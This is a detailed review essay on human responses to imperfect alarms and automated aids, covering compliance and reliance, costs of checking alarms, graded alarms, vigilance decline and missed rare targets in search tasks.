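A supervisor also has to decide how far to rely on an alarm while it is silent. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent) might be two separate kinds of trust in a warning system. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed this distinction. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. If so, a designer who lowers the alarm threshold, and so causes more false alarms, can expect people to ignore more alarms but not to worry more when the system is silent.

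In an experiment by Dixon and Wickens (2006), which Schuler summarises, participants flew ten simulated missions and monitored gauges for system failures, with an alarm that either gave false alarms or missed failures. They monitored the gauges less well when the alarm gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures, so the two effects seemed largely separate.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) then challenged the separation between reliance and compliance. They gave some participants an alarm whose only errors were false alarms and others one whose only errors were misses, each 60% reliable. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People with the alarm that gave false alarms also did worse on a simultaneous tracking task than people with the alarm that missed events or with no alarm. If this is typical, people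 who have heard too many false alarms also stop trusting the alarm when it is silent, and lose much of its benefit.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms are not generally worse than misses. In a study by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots were better at spotting conflicts with other aircraft, and at their other task, when the warning system gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. This result is more relevant to where to set the threshold than to reliance, because false alarms could harm reliance and still do less damage than misses.

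The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives Meyer weak support. In the three groups with an NPV of 0.86 or more, every student let at least 90% of green-light containers pass in the second block, although between half and nine-tenths of the alarms in these groups were false. The support is weak partly because the experimenters varied the base rate, so the students with the least reliable alarms also had the most reliable green lights. The students also could not check the containers, so their only way to act on a doubt about a green light was to rework a container that was at least 86% likely to be fine, whereas participants in Dixon and Wickens's experiment could look at a gauge.

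In the group with a PPV of 0.9, by contrast, green lights were wrong 59% of the time, so the best strategy was to treat every green light as an alarm. Only two of the ten students did this. Manzey and colleagues call it a complete loss of reliance, but it was the right response. People may find it harder to act when an alarm is silent than to ignore one that sounds, even when the odds equally favour both.

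Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), tested whether the danger of a miss affects how people respond to an imperfect aid. They had 72 students use one to search blurry pictures for the digit 3, and the students could look again for a small penalty. They told some students that the task was cancer screening with an alarm system, and others that it was sorting two types of tissue. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the "cancer" group often looked again after both kinds of output, while the "tissue" group did so much less. False alarms may therefore make people doubt an alarm's silence mainly when they fear a miss.

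Wiczorek and Meyer don't regard the dispute as settled. Even when the aid's PPV and NPV were both 0.8, the students rechecked "no target" outputs more often than "target" outputs. This may be because reliance is easier to damage than compliance, rather than because false alarms specifically reduce reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

Both sides agree that people rely less on an alarm that misses failures. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave groups of students alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of failures. Every group and its alarm together detected more failures than a group with no alarm. But students with the least reliable alarm had to watch more closely and did relatively worse on one of their other tasks.

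### Trust or calculation

Many researchers explain the cry-wolf effect by trust, arguing that false alarms make people see the alarm as unreliable, so they trust it less and answer it less. Wiczorek and Manzey tested this explanation in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010). Like the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, theirs had 56 students at a simulated chemical plant, with the same sex ratio and mean age. The students are apparently the same people, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

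Before the main task, the students estimated how often the alarms were right and marked how much they trusted them on a 20-centimetre line. Their estimates were fairly good, though too low for the most reliable alarms and too high for the least reliable. The share of alarms they answered correlated at 0.65 with these estimates and at only 0.35 with trust. A mediation analysis, which tested whether the estimates affected responses by way of trust, found no sign that they did.

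Trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5, where the alarms were least predictable, and higher at 0.1, even though the alarms there were nearly always wrong. Students at 0.1 may have felt sure how to interpret a red light and reported that certainty as trust. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that when people can't check an alarm, they may choose the most efficient strategy whether or not they trust it.

This conclusion is probably too strong. The experimenters told the students how often the alarms would be right, which few control rooms could do accurately, so calculation was unusually easy. A sample of 56 is also small for a mediation analysis, and a single mark on a line is a crude measure of trust. Most importantly, nine of the 23 students with PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3 used a mixed strategy, which nobody who calculated correctly would have chosen.

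Other studies disagree about trust. Wiczorek and Manzey cite two that found a close link between trust and responses, and one by Bustamante (2009) that found little evidence that trust explains responses. Schuler's experiment, in which 125 students looked for threats in drone images with an automated aid, also counts against a simple trust explanation. In the group where 18% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.18), average trust was 0.48 in both the first and last quarters of the experiment, but the share of alarms the students followed without checking fell from 26% to 6%. However, these students could check the images, and their trust ratings also covered the times when the aid gave no alarm, which was correct 96% of the time.

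### Pooling the experiments

Schuler also did a meta-analysis of 22 studies, selected from 20,485 different records found in a database search covering 1996 to 2021. In these studies, people did at least two tasks at once, with an imperfect automated aid for one of them.

For each rise of 10 percentage points in PPV, people followed about 7 more alarms in every 100 without checking (12 articles). For the same rise in NPV, they relied on about 9 more silences in every 100 (nine articles). The difference between the two slopes was not statistically significant. Schuler related compliance only to PPV and reliance only to NPV, so the results can't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance.

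The slopes are group averages, so they are weak evidence of how any one person behaves. The average would still rise gradually if each person switched abruptly from ignoring alarms to answering them, but at a different PPV. Some people in these studies could have checked the alarms but chose not to, so the compliance figure isn't specific to alarms that nobody can check.

When people could check, they tended to do so at low PPVs and to follow the alarm at PPVs above about 70%. Schuler takes this as a sign that they checked sensibly, because a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that people whose aid was less than about 70% reliable did worse than people with no aid. But the two figures may agree by coincidence, since overall reliability is a different quantity from PPV. The detector in the 1% stream from the first section gives the right output 95% of the time, yet only 15% of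 its alarms are real.

### Graded alarms

One remedy for the cry-wolf effect is a likelihood alarm, which also indicates how probable it is that an event is real. In the 1% stream, the ordinary detector sounds 585 times in 10,000 events. Suppose it gave a red alarm only for evidence so strong that 1 harmless event in 1,000 would produce it, and an amber alarm for everything else that it now flags. If the evidence follows the two bell-shaped hills described earlier, the alarms would divide like this:

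| Alarm | Real events | Harmless events | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Red | 44 | 10 | 81% |
| Amber | 46 | 485 | 9% |

A supervisor who ignores alarms with a PPV of 15%, as many of the students in Berlin probably would, catches none of the 100 real events. If she answers only the red alarms, she catches 44 of them and makes 10 wasted responses. Another 46 real events are amber, which marks an alarm as probably false. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wasted response, ignoring amber alarms is about right, because their PPV is slightly below 10%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, she should answer amber alarms too, but the colour may lead her to ignore them.

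In theory, a supervisor who can only answer or ignore an alarm needs just one threshold. If the designers have set it at the best level for the base rate and for how bad misses and false alarms are, a graded alarm can't improve on it. A graded alarm helps when conditions change, because she can then change her own threshold, for example by answering amber alarms only when several crews are free.

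Experiments on likelihood alarms have had mixed results. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Wiczorek and Manzey in which these alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. Schuler describes an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues (1988) in which a four-level alarm helped only when the person's other task was difficult. It ran for about 8,000 trials but had only six students. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) found that a likelihood display did not help people tell enemy submarines from other objects in a simulated radar task, although it changed how readily they reported an enemy submarine and where they looked.

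A simpler approach is to tell people how often the alarm is right when it sounds (its PPV), without changing the alarm itself. Wang and colleagues (2009) tested this with an aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies, and people who knew the PPV relied on the aid more appropriately than those who did not. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) instead told people how often their aid detected real failures and how often it correctly stayed silent, and performance did not improve. This difference makes sense because someone who has just heard an alarm needs its PPV, which can't be calculated from those two rates without the base rate of failures.

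## When do people check an alarm before acting, and what does checking cost?

A supervisor with access to other data can check whether an alarm is right before responding. In the two-stage account of Manzey and colleagues, she first judges the alarm by how often such alarms are right, and checks the other data only if she is still in doubt.

This account comes from research on air traffic control, where software monitors the same traffic as the controller and gives an alert when a situation meets set criteria. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, examined cases in which controllers waited for more information before responding to an alert. They argue that traditional signal detection theory doesn't fully explain these decisions. The theory treats every response as a yes or a no, and a controller who is waiting has given neither. They also examined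 cases in which controllers acted independently of the alert. These cases don't fit the two stages well, because a controller who is already watching two aircraft closely may have checked them before the alert sounds.

If people decide in two stages, they should check most often at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most doubt. They should check least at 0.1, where they can be 90% sure that the alarm is false, and at 0.9, where they can be 90% sure that it is true. Manzey and colleagues predicted this pattern and tested it in three experiments.

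### Checking in the simulated chemical plant

In the first of these (their Experiment 2), 80 students ordered chemicals and judged containers by a red or green light. The five PPVs were the same as for the students who could not check. These students could click a "check" button, pick the container from a list and wait two seconds for a coloured image of the heat inside it, which always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, and the student could not order chemicals during it.

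At every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, students mostly responded to alarms by checking, so the hump did not appear. Students with the two lowest PPVs checked almost every alarm, although most of their checks showed that nothing was wrong. At 0.9, students more often followed the alarm without checking, but only five of the 16 did so for at least 90% of alarms in the second block.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check alarms. None of the 32 students whose alarms had PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored nearly all of them, and ignoring became rarer from the first block to the second. Among students who could not check, 16 of the 35 whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less had ignored nearly every one. Similarly, Bliss's review of his own experiments, with PPVs of 0.5 to 0.75, found that at most 12% of people answered all or none of the alarms when they could check them, far fewer than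 when they could not.

Because they checked so often, the students with the least reliable alarms made the most accurate decisions. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. A fairer measure of checking is how much it improved on the best they could have done without it. Ignoring every alarm at 0.1 would have been right 90% of the time, so checking added 8 percentage points. It added 25 points at 0.3 and 12 at 0.7. At 0.9 the students did slightly worse than if they had followed every alarm. Since a check always led to the right response, they must have ignored some alarms without checking them.

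The students also checked some green lights: about 40% of them when a green light was right 93% of the time, but almost none when it was right 98% of the time. When students could not check, this small difference in accuracy had no visible effect on what they did.

The check was longer in Experiment 3, where 60 students had to spend about 14 seconds inspecting both the temperature and the pressure of a container. They checked somewhat less overall, and the reduction was larger for green lights than for alarms, but checking was still the main response at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

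Extra work changed students' responses more than a longer check did. In Experiment 4, another 60 students also had to exchange the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they followed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the main response only at 0.3 and 0.5. At an NPV of 0.93, students checked only about 9% of green lights.

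### Were the students checking too much?

Manzey and colleagues describe the checking at low PPVs as a kind of over-checking, meaning that people check when they can expect to lose more than they gain by it. They don't calculate when checking stops being worthwhile, but their payoffs allow a rough estimate. A wrong decision lost two points instead of earning two, a difference of four points. In the experiment without checks, students with PPVs of 0.5 or less placed about 75 orders in a block of about 13 minutes, at 1.5 points each, so eight seconds of ordering was worth about 1.15 points.

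At a PPV of p, a student who uses the best all-or-nothing strategy without checking is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect check removes this risk, so it pays when:

4 × (the smaller of p and 1 − p) > 1.15

On this estimate, checking saves more points than it uses when the PPV is between about 0.29 and 0.71. The students at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 were therefore right to check, though only just at 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.1, each check took ordering time worth 1.15 points and saved an average of 0.4 points.

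The same calculation for the other two experiments makes the students look worse in one and better in the other. For Experiment 4, the calculation assumes that a check again took about eight seconds, and it uses the students' earnings from both of their other tasks.

| Experiment | Value of the time a check took | PPVs at which checking pays | PPVs at which checking was the main response |
|---|---|---|---|
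| 2: short check | 1.15 points | 0.29–0.71 | 0.1–0.7 |
| 3: longer check | 2.0 points | Practically none | 0.1–0.7 |
| 4: short check, extra task | 1.7 points | 0.42–0.58 | 0.3 and 0.5 |

In Experiment 4, the students who began to ignore alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and to follow them at 0.7 were moving towards the strategy that earned the most points. Manzey and colleagues also think the extra work made decisions more rational at the extreme PPVs. This holds when each faulty container is worth two points. In a real plant, the same change could lead a busy operator to ignore the one alarm in ten that is real.

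There is good reason to doubt these estimates of the points lost per check, because the students lost fewer orders than their checking time would imply. In Experiment 2, students with PPVs of 0.5 or less placed about 14 fewer orders per block than those who could not check, a loss of 21 points. They saw about 47 alarms per block on average. If they checked every alarm and no green lights, each check lost them only about 0.45 points, and checking gains more points than it loses at any PPV between about 0.11 and 0.89. Students in Experiment 3 placed 59 orders, the same as in the first block of Experiment 2, even though each check took longer. Perhaps people worked faster between checks, or checked during pauses in the ordering task. The lower estimate is uncertain too, because it comes from comparing different groups of students.

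Whether checking at a PPV of 0.1 was a mistake depends on how many points a check cost. At 1.15 points a check, a student who checked every alarm lost about 30 points per block compared with ignoring them all, which would have earned her roughly 290 in total. At 0.45 points, she lost about 2. Over-checking was clearer with green lights. At an NPV of 0.93, checking one saved 0.28 points on average, less than a check cost in either case.

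### Why people accept one risk and not the other

A student who follows an alarm with a PPV of 0.9 has a 10% chance of reworking a good container, and a student who ignores an alarm with a PPV of 0.1 has the same chance of letting a faulty container through. Both errors had the same penalty, but most students accepted the first risk far more readily than the second. The asymmetry persisted in Experiment 4, where students checked alarms significantly more often at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7.

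Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have felt that a miss was worse, regardless of the points, because they were playing operators in a chemical plant. Or people may generally find it more forgivable to be wrong by following a machine's signal than by ignoring it. The second explanation resembles "action bias", which other researchers have studied in goalkeepers facing penalty kicks. First results from another series of experiments in the same laboratory supported the second explanation, but Manzey and colleagues say it needs more research.

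The first explanation requires only a mild preference for avoiding misses. If a check lost a student 1.15 points, checking at a PPV of 0.1 was worthwhile for anyone who felt that a miss was about three times as bad as a needless rework. If it lost them 0.45 points, a miss had to feel only slightly worse than a needless rework. The green lights also fit this explanation better. A student who lets a green-lit container pass is going along with the machine, yet students checked about 40% of green lights that had only a 7% chance of being wrong. Accepting a wrong green light means missing a fault, just as wrongly ignoring an alarm does.

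In most control rooms a miss is worse than a wasted response, often more than three times as bad. Habits that lose a student points may therefore work well for a dispatcher. When a miss was nine times as bad as a wasted response, the cost model recommended checking an alarm with a 15% chance of being true (its PPV), even though the check could be wrong.

### An expensive check

People gave up much more by checking in Schuler's experiment, in which 125 students looked for threats in drone images. In each ten-second trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, for up to 10 points, and decided whether there was a threat, for up to 5. They could see only one display at a time, so they had to stop watching the circle to look at the images. The images always showed whether a threat was present.

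Schuler compared tracking scores in trials with and without a check, and estimated that each check lost 3.97 points. A wrong answer about a threat only forfeited the 5 points for a right one, so even at a PPV of 0.5 a check could save no more than 2.5 points on average. By this estimate, checking always lost more points than it saved. The students should have ignored every alarm in the three groups with PPVs below 0.5, followed every alarm in the other two, and always assumed there was no threat when the aid gave no alarm.

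Nobody told these students how reliable the aid was, but they learned the right answer after each trial. Over 100 trials they moved towards the best strategy without reaching it:

| PPV | Alarms checked, first quarter | Alarms checked, last quarter | Ignored without checking, last quarter | Followed without checking, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 66% | 59% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.33 | 63% | 54% | 28% | 18% |
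| 0.46 | 85% | 65% | 5% | 29% |
| 0.57 | 65% | 40% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.67 | 65% | 44% | 2% | 54% |

Students again varied widely around these averages. In the last quarter, 45 of the 125 students still checked at least 90% of alarms, down from 59 in the first. Many also kept checking when the aid was silent. The group whose aid was right 96% of the time when it stayed silent still checked a third of those silences at the end.

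At the lowest PPVs, people in Michigan ignored alarms more often as the experiment went on, whereas in Experiment 2 in Berlin they ignored them less often. The cost of checking could explain the difference, since it was about 80% of the cost of a mistake in Michigan and between 11% and 29% in Berlin. People seem to respond to the cost of checking when it is high, but slowly and not enough.

Schuler's estimate that each check lost a student 3.97 points is probably too high as well. The students tracked better with practice and also checked less as time went on, so trials without a check tended to come later, when tracking had already improved. In the group with a PPV of 0.18, tracking scores rose by about 1.7 points per trial between the first and last quarters, while the share of trials with a check fell only from about 57% to 44%. Even at 3.97 points per check, that fall explains less than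 a third of the rise in scores. Students who checked often may also have been worse at tracking to begin with. If a check actually lost them less than about 2.3 points, the students with a PPV of 0.46, who checked the most, were right to do so. However, Schuler's calculation leaves out the half point that students lost for every second they took to report a real threat, so checking a true alarm also reduced the reward for reporting it.

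These calculations all leave out what people learn from checking. The Michigan students found out after every trial whether the aid had been right, and the Berlin experimenters had told participants its exact record. A control-room supervisor may have neither kind of information. If she stops checking alarms because most are false, she may not notice when a new sensor or a change in the weather makes more of them real.

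### Checking the right things

Only three of the articles in Schuler's meta-analysis reported how often people checked alarms. On average, people checked about 5 fewer alarms per 100 for each rise of 10 percentage points in PPV. Two articles reported how often people checked silences, and the same rise in NPV went with about 9 fewer checks per 100 silences. These estimates are crude because they come from straight lines fitted to so few studies. They can't show whether checking declines steadily or, as in Experiment 2, hardly changes until the alarm is nearly always right.

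The number of checks matters less when people check the signals most likely to be wrong. Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues (2020) in which 60 students did the drone task. For half of their trials, 54% of the aid's alarms (its PPV) and 92% of its silences (its NPV) were correct. One group knew these two numbers, another knew only how often the aid was right overall, and a third knew how often it detected real threats and how often it stayed silent when there was no threat. In the second half of those trials, each group checked between 65% and 74% of alarms. But the group that knew the PPV and NPV checked only 14% of silences, compared with 49% and 64% in the other groups. The PPV and NPV group also had the highest total scores.

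In a later experiment with 78 students, telling participants the PPV (0.67) and NPV (0.75) did not significantly change how often they checked or how many points they earned. The two values are so close that knowing them gives a person little reason to check one kind of output more than the other.

### When the situation gets worse during the check

In the Berlin experiments, a container stayed in place while the student inspected it, and a late correct answer earned as much as an early one. When an alarm concerns a patient or a fire, the harm grows while the supervisor checks, so she has to decide when to act as well as what to do.

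The psychologist José Kerstholt studied such tasks at the Dutch research organisation TNO. *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996) reports that earlier research consistently found that people prefer to gather information before acting when their system is deteriorating. Whether this is sensible depends partly on how often the apparent trouble is a false alarm. In *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Situation*, Kerstholt (1995) therefore varied the probability of false alarms and the time pressure, and modelled the task mathematically to judge whether people adapted their strategy.

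In the cost model, the decision to check first should depend on both how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a delay would do. In its worked example, responding at once was better when the probability of a real alarm was above 80%, but a harmful delay lowered that threshold to 20%. A person who always checks first will therefore do well when false alarms are common and the situation worsens slowly, but badly when most alarms are real and even a short delay does harm.

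Practice may not correct the habit. In *Het effect van training op de selectie van een beslisstrategie* (1994), a study of training in a dynamic task, Kerstholt concluded that training does not lead people to the best strategy unless they are also told how to approach the task. Training did help under severe time pressure, which made people with minimal training worse at combining the information they had but did not have this effect on well-trained people. A centre that wants dispatchers to send a crew before they finish asking questions may therefore have to tell them to.

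### Checks that can be wrong

In the Berlin and Michigan experiments, every check gave the right answer. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that many real checks don't, and they leave open how much doubt a check must remove before people use it as readily as their students did. People might stop using an unreliable check, as they stop responding to an unreliable alarm, or they might check twice.

The volunteers were also nearly all novices, with about an hour of experience and a few euros or dollars at stake. They dealt with one alarm at a time, and responding took only a click. Manzey and colleagues suspect that this ease made students too willing to follow alarms at high PPVs, since responding in a real plant usually takes much more work. Experts may also be less likely than novices to follow imperfect automation when they can do the task themselves. As evidence, Schuler cites a study by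 Sanchez and colleagues (2014) that used a simulator of an agricultural vehicle.

Assuming a perfect check also ignores the possibility that the check and the alarm are wrong for the same reason. Steam that sets off a smoke detector may also blur the camera image an operator uses to verify the alarm. In the stream where 1% of events are real, there are 90 real alarms and 495 false ones. If a check confirms 90% of real events and clears 90% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, it confirms 81 of the real alarms and about 50 of the false ones.

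Suppose that half the false alarms have a cause that also makes the check wrong every time. The check then confirms about 272 false alarms instead of 50. The table compares these two checks with a third that only rereads the same sensor, using the earlier costs of 9 for a miss, 1 for a wasted trip and 0.2 for a check.

| | Independent check | Half the false alarms also mislead the check | Same sensor again |
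|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms confirmed, out of 90 | 81 | 81 | 90 |
| False alarms confirmed, out of 495 | 50 | 272 | 495 |
| Chance that a confirmed alarm is real | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Chance that a cleared alarm is real | 2% | 4% | No alarms cleared |
| Saving per alarm, compared with dispatching at once | 0.42 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

The shared cause removes nine-tenths of the check's value and is hard to detect. The check clears only 45% of false alarms, the events operators use it on, but it can still clear 90% of all harmless events because it makes fewer mistakes when the detector is silent. A manager who tested it on a random sample of harmless events would therefore find nothing wrong.

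A less accurate check can therefore be better if its errors have different causes from the alarm's. With the same costs, an independent check that got 80% of events right would save 0.20 per alarm, about five times as much as the 90% check that shares a cause of error with the alarm. For a leak alarm based on pressure, this favours a camera or a person on site over a second pressure gauge.

The shared cause can also be the operator's own theory, as when the staff in Edmonton attributed each further alarm to a bubble. The residents who called 911 about a smell didn't know about the pressure readings or the bubble theory, so their calls were independent evidence of a leak.

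## What happens to judgement when real events are rare?

In the simulated chemical plant, even the students who saw the fewest faulty containers saw about five in every 100. Many control-room staff go whole shifts without one real emergency. This causes two problems that people often confuse. The vigilance decrement is a fall, over the course of a watch, in the share of real events that people notice. The low-prevalence effect is a rise in the share of real events that people miss when those events are rare ("prevalence" is the medical word for base rate), and it occurs even when people can study each case for as long as they like. A break can restore an operator's attention, but it doesn't make real events more common.

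### Decline over a watch

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the decline in vigilance in the 1940s with a clock test. Volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and had to report the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. It was reduced or removed when volunteers had a half-hour break, got a telephone call during the watch or were told how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

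The double steps in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. An operator should therefore be less likely to miss an alarm that stays on the screen until she accepts it than a door that opens briefly on camera.

People may report fewer events because they demand more evidence, because they have become worse at telling real events from harmless ones, or because they have temporarily stopped looking. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out that the detection rate alone can't distinguish the first explanation, a change in threshold, from the second, a change in discriminability (d′).

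People detect fewer rare events as a watch goes on, and researchers have changed their minds about why. In the 1970s, Swets concluded that the whole decline often occurred because people needed stronger evidence before reporting an event. He also concluded that d′, a measure of how well people distinguish events from non-events, fell by about 20% in the studies where it fell significantly. See and colleagues (1995) then pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that this ability usually did fall, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71. In tasks where people had to compare each sight or sound with a remembered standard, the effect was 0.72 when events came quickly and 0.38 when they came slowly.

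Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that much of this loss came from the way d′ is calculated. Most people in these experiments make almost no false alarms. If they become stricter, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so d′ falls even if they discriminate just as well as before. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged creatures, and gave one group some tempting wrong answers, such as creatures without four legs. When they compared only the targets with these lures, the threshold still became stricter but the loss of discriminability disappeared.

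Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but think it goes too far to reject every loss of discriminability. They describe a newer method that tracks how responses change with signal strength. Results from this method showed lower discriminability, a stricter threshold and more lapses, when people failed to respond at all. But when other researchers applied it to a large data set that had seemed to show a loss of discriminability, they found evidence of lapses instead.

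The main explanations for the decline fit different parts of this evidence. Resource theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental capacity, which could lower discriminability. Mind-wandering would produce lapses. An explanation based on expectations accounts for the threshold. It holds that people start a watch expecting too many events, then report fewer and fewer until their reports roughly match the number of real events, which is probability matching again. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, part of the decline comes from people learning the base rate, not from a failure of attention. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case, and the mixed results support them.

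### Misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group found the same problem when people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives.

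Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in screeners who had just qualified. The best evidence from experienced staff comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half were cancers.

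The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the base rate was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

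People can also miss a rare kind of target when other kinds are common. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so the gap may not be entirely due to expecting them less. Still, an operator who deals with real faults every day could be poor at spotting a kind of fault that happens once in ten years.

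### How much of the rise is a change of threshold?

A stricter threshold alone could produce a rise in misses as large as the one Wolfe and colleagues found. The detector from the first section has a d′ of about 2.9. With a neutral threshold it misses 7% of real events, the same share that their volunteers missed at a base rate of 50%. The table shows its miss rate under three rules for setting the threshold, with d′ unchanged.

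| Rule for setting the threshold | Misses when 50% are real | Misses when 1% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Best if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad | 7% | 54% |
| Best if a miss is nine times as bad | 1% | 26% |
| Make equal numbers of misses and false alarms | 7% | 39% |

*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (Schwark et al., 2012) suggests that people try to follow the last of these rules. This is natural, but it ignores how bad each mistake is. People following either of the other two rules would also miss far more events at the lower base rate, because the optimal threshold becomes stricter as real events become rarer. A rise in misses therefore does not prove that people are judging badly.

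Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. The change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) was small and could have been due to chance. Novices and professionals did not differ reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts in threshold, which can be a sign that journals published the most striking results, but Caruso and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to real differences between studies. Even if they are wrong, the shift is probably too large to be an artefact.

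The mammogram study is less clear. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, which was not a significant difference. If the evidence follows two bell curves, one for cancers and one for healthy cases, their d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. A change of threshold alone would have raised their misses from 12% to about 17%, less than a third of the actual rise. But the clinic readings covered only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, so a gap in d′ of this size could easily be chance.

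The same figures suggest that the radiologists did not overreact to the rarity of cancer. Measured as a likelihood ratio, their threshold for flagging a case was about twice as strict in the clinic as in the laboratory. The fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% would justify a threshold 99 times as strict if the harms of missed cancers and needless follow-ups stayed the same. Their threshold in the clinic was about right if a missed cancer is judged 80 times as bad as a needless follow-up. If it is judged worse than that, they should flag more cases.

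People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that nothing is there. Stopping early is harder to defend than a stricter threshold, at least where looking for a few more seconds is little burden. The two are also hard to tell apart in the data, because an object that nobody looks at can produce neither a hit nor a false alarm.

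Hasty answers can't be the whole explanation. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reprints the abstract of an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People made more false alarms, as expected if they needed less evidence to say "yes", but they did not rush their very frequent "yes" answers.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared how often 60 people's minds wandered when 10% or 50% of searches contained a target. If they are right, rare targets and long watches both cause some misses through mind wandering, and a stricter threshold for reporting a target accounts for fewer misses than the pooled results suggest.

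Most of these experiments used still pictures, shown one at a time. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, contrast this with the work of a lifeguard, who watches a moving scene continuously. The lifeguard has no separate pictures to finish, so stopping too early can't directly explain her misses. Many control-room displays are more like her moving scene than a series of still pictures.

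### When rarity makes people see more

Levari and colleagues (2018) found the opposite effect when they showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the in-between dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the effect of making blue dots rarer depended on whether people were told if each answer was right. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the next 400 were. People became stricter about what counted as blue with feedback and laxer without it. The result was similar when people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, but those who had just done the task with feedback stayed strict afterwards.

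Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. A person without feedback notices only that she is saying "yes" less often, so she may suspect she has become too strict and correct for it. A person with feedback sees that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, because there are so many harmless cases, and becomes stricter to avoid them.

The widening seems to depend on more than a lack of feedback. The dots and shapes had no sharp boundary between categories, and people judged them one at a time. In tasks closer to real work, removing feedback has mostly only weakened or eliminated the low-prevalence effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested novices and experts on images of blood cells. With feedback, both groups became less willing to call a cell cancerous when cancerous cells were rare.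 Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly. Another study found the same pattern in fingerprint examiners.

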